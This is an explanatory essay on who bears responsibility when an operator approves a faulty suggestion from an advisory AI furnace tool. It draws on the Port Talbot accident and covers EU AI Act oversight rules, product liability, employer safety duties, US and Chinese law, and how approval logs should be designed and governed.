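The Health and Safety Executive criticises what the people at that meeting did. Nobody effectively calculated the rising level of liquid iron, and people who did not need to be near the furnace stayed there after the staff had identified the danger. But the Executive also finds it "not surprising that errors were made", even by competent people, because they had no precise procedures for the situation, the most experienced leak-finder was absent, and many of them did not know who had the authority to stop the recovery.

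The pumps had broken down six times in about five weeks. To save money, the company had postponed repairs to valves that would have sped up the search for leaks. It had never carried out the cooling system assessment recommended in 1994/95, and the committee that kept extending the furnace's life had no safety professional on it.

Prosecutors brought no manslaughter charges. Corus pleaded guilty to two offences under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and the court fined it £1.33 million and ordered it to pay £1.74 million in costs. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Corus blast survivor wins payout [UK]*, Corus also admitted civil liability, and a man with burns to 43% of his body won a six-figure payout.

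Investigators who worked this way on the invented case would spend much more time on the nine days before the accident than on the operator's 20 seconds. The uncalibrated sensor resembles the overload protection that nobody adjusted. One British case can't show what other investigators would do, or how managers would treat the operator in the weeks before an official report. But it does support naming an approver, because confusion over who could stop the recovery was itself a hazard.

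### Does the EU AI Act cover an advisory furnace tool?

Most of the AI Act's demanding rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The organisation must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) notes that people disagree about what the required skills and authority mean in practice.

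A purely advisory furnace tool is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. Under Article 6(1), AI in machinery is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the machine itself, and if the law also requires an outside body to assess the product.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the test for a safety component in July 2026. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of "performance optimisation" no longer counts as one, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does. The hypothetical tool arguably fits both descriptions, since the plant bought it to save energy and its bad suggestion led to an injury. The supplier would say that a suggestion endangers nobody until a person accepts it. The worker's lawyer could answer that people often accept wrong advice. No court has had to decide, because these rules do not apply yet.

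The supplier's description of the tool may matter too. A component has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A tool advertised as protecting wall panels may therefore be more likely to meet this definition than one advertised only as lowering electricity bills.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires outside assessment only for listed categories, including machine-learning components with "self-evolving" behaviour that ensure safety functions. A tool that only suggests cheaper settings is not on the list.

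Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act would not apply directly even to a high-risk furnace tool. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few articles apply, and required the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this should spare manufacturers a separate assessment under each law. The Commission must reflect Article 14 in the new requirements but does not have to carry over Article 26. The maker would have to design the tool for human oversight, while the steelworks' duty to appoint a competent overseer would have to come from other law.

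The Act's high-risk rules for AI in products such as machinery now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For its separate list of high-risk uses, such as managing workers, the rules start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. A high-risk system on the market before the rules start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, is still in force in December 2026. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) interprets the change as bringing no immediate new obligations for all machinery.

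If the invented tool is not high-risk, Article 4 of the AI Act already covers the steelworks, since it is not among the few articles that apply to high-risk AI in machinery. It requires suppliers and users of AI to take measures to help their staff understand the technology. The Digital Omnibus softened this duty, and employers do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

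### Who pays the injured worker?

Product liability law could matter more to the injured worker than the AI Act. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 treats software as a product. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A tool sold before then falls under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

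Under the new directive, the worker has to prove that the software was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove carelessness. The software's failure to compare two available temperatures might count as a defect, since sensor faults are foreseeable in a steelworks. The supplier could reply that the defect was in the sensor. If the technical questions make proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the worker shows that it is likely. The court can also order the supplier to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the supplier refuses.

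The operator's approval gives the supplier little protection against this claim. Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, although the supplier may be able to recover some of the money from others afterwards. The integrator could also be liable if it sold the combined system under its own name or substantially modified the software. The directive does not cover the burned panel because it excludes property used only for professional purposes, so the steelworks would have to rely on its contracts and insurance for that loss.

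The employer's duties come mainly from safety law. Directive 89/391/EEC requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". Hiring outside specialists does not relieve the employer of that duty, and workers' own obligations do not reduce it. In the invented case, the employer could not defend itself simply by showing that an operator had pressed "accept" or that an integrator had designed the screen. The employer also had to assess the risks and consult workers before introducing the technology.

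Compensation varies by country. In Germany, statutory accident insurance pays for workplace injuries, and an injured worker generally can't sue the employer or a colleague unless that party caused the injury intentionally. The insurer can try to recover its costs from somebody who was grossly negligent. If the employer wanted the operator to pay for the panel, labour courts would consider the degree of fault. An employee normally pays nothing for slight negligence and a share for ordinary negligence. Accepting a plausible message after 20 seconds looks unlikely to count as gross negligence, particularly if the rest of the crew works at the same speed.

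### The United States and China

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 14 for factories. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. Workers' compensation usually pays the injured worker and prevents a lawsuit against the employer, so the worker would sue the supplier or the integrator instead. In some states, a jury can assign part of the fault to the employer even though the worker cannot sue it. The operator's approval might then reduce what the supplier pays, which it would not do under the new European directive.

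American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A party is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose adding the temperature comparison costs $20,000, a misleading sensor has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and the accident would cost $5 million. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so leaving out the comparison looks negligent. The formula is less helpful for judging the operator, because the cost of one extra check is small but the cost of checking every suggestion on every shift is not.

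China's Work Safety Law, last amended in 2021, puts more emphasis on individuals. It makes the person in charge of a company the first person responsible for safety. If that person's neglect of their duties causes an accident, the authorities can fine them 40% of a year's income for an ordinary accident and a higher percentage for more serious ones. Prosecutors can also charge operators and supervisors whose breaches of safety rules cause serious accidents. Workers have a right to refuse orders that break the rules or force them to take dangerous risks, which could protect an operator whose supervisor insisted on following an unsafe AI suggestion.

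### The record an investigator needs

At Port Talbot, investigators reconstructed events from temperature, pressure, flow and gas readings. These showed when the hydrogen rose but not who had noticed, and the people involved still disagreed about that after an extensive investigation. A furnace log should therefore record what was on the operator's screen as well as what was happening in the furnace.

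| What to record | Entry in the invented case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Panel sensor at 40 °C; cooling-water temperature not connected | Whether the software had the reading that contradicted the sensor |
| Model version and limits | Version 4.2, installed three weeks earlier; panel limit 82 °C | Whether an update or a changed limit affected the advice |
| Suggestion | 60 to 70 MW for six minutes; predicted panel temperature 80 °C | What the supplier's software proposed |
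| What was shown | Panel temperature on the message; water temperature on another screen; two alarms waiting | What the operator could see without searching |
| Time | 90 seconds allowed, 20 used | Whether there was time for a check |
| Response and reason | Accepted; the screen did not ask for a reason | What the operator decided, and whether the plant asked why |

An investigator also needs the calibration records and the staffing list, which are usually kept separately from the log. With only the log, the investigator would see a quick approval but not the nine days in which the employer could have fixed the sensor.

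A twenty-second approval looks careless to someone who knows that a worker was burned. The investigator can correct for this by checking how long the crew usually takes to approve a setting. If the typical approval takes 18 seconds, the operator was following normal practice, and managers had the data to know it. The investigator could also show the same screen to ten operators who don't know the outcome. If seven accept the suggestion, replacing the original operator would not have made the furnace much safer.

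The plant should keep these records for longer than six months, because the new product liability directive generally gives an injured person three years to start a claim after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. Neither the supplier nor the employer should hold the only copy, since the log may be evidence against them. A copy that neither can alter would be safer.

### When managers use the log against operators

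A manager can use the log that protects an operator after an accident to see who rejects the most advice. When an operator rejects a suggestion, the manager can see the saving that the software had predicted, but not any accident that the rejection prevented.

The careful crew in the earlier example shows how misleading this can be. It rejected 100 suggestions, of which 45 were bad. Each suggestion had a predicted saving of €50, so a dashboard would show €5,000 in lost savings. In fact, the crew gave up €2,750 on the 55 good suggestions and avoided losses of €90,000 on the bad ones. If managers disciplined the crew for its rejections, operators would learn to press "accept", and the plant would lose the safeguard it relies on. After an accident, the same dashboard could be used as evidence that the employer had pressured the approver.

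In Germany, section 87(1), number 6, of the Works Constitution Act gives the works council a right of co-determination over technical systems designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to systems capable of such monitoring, even if the employer does not intend to use them that way. An approval log with operators' names would almost certainly qualify. If the employer and the works council can't agree on its use, a conciliation committee decides, so the works council can insist on negotiated rules but cannot block the system indefinitely.

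An agreement could replace names with codes and allow managers to identify an operator only after an accident or a serious near miss. Some airlines have a similar arrangement for flight data, in which a trusted person, often from the pilots' union, controls whether a flight's data can be linked to its crew. The agreement could also rule out discipline for rejecting a suggestion in good faith, even if the rejection turns out to be wrong. Complete immunity would go too far, because the plant must be able to act if somebody approves suggestions without looking at the screen or disables an alarm.

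The AI Act may protect operators even if it does not cover the furnace tool. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If the steelworks bought a second AI system to score operators on how they respond to suggestions, Articles 14 and 26 would apply directly to that system from 2 December 2027. The plant would have to tell the operators before the scoring began and assign a competent person to oversee it.
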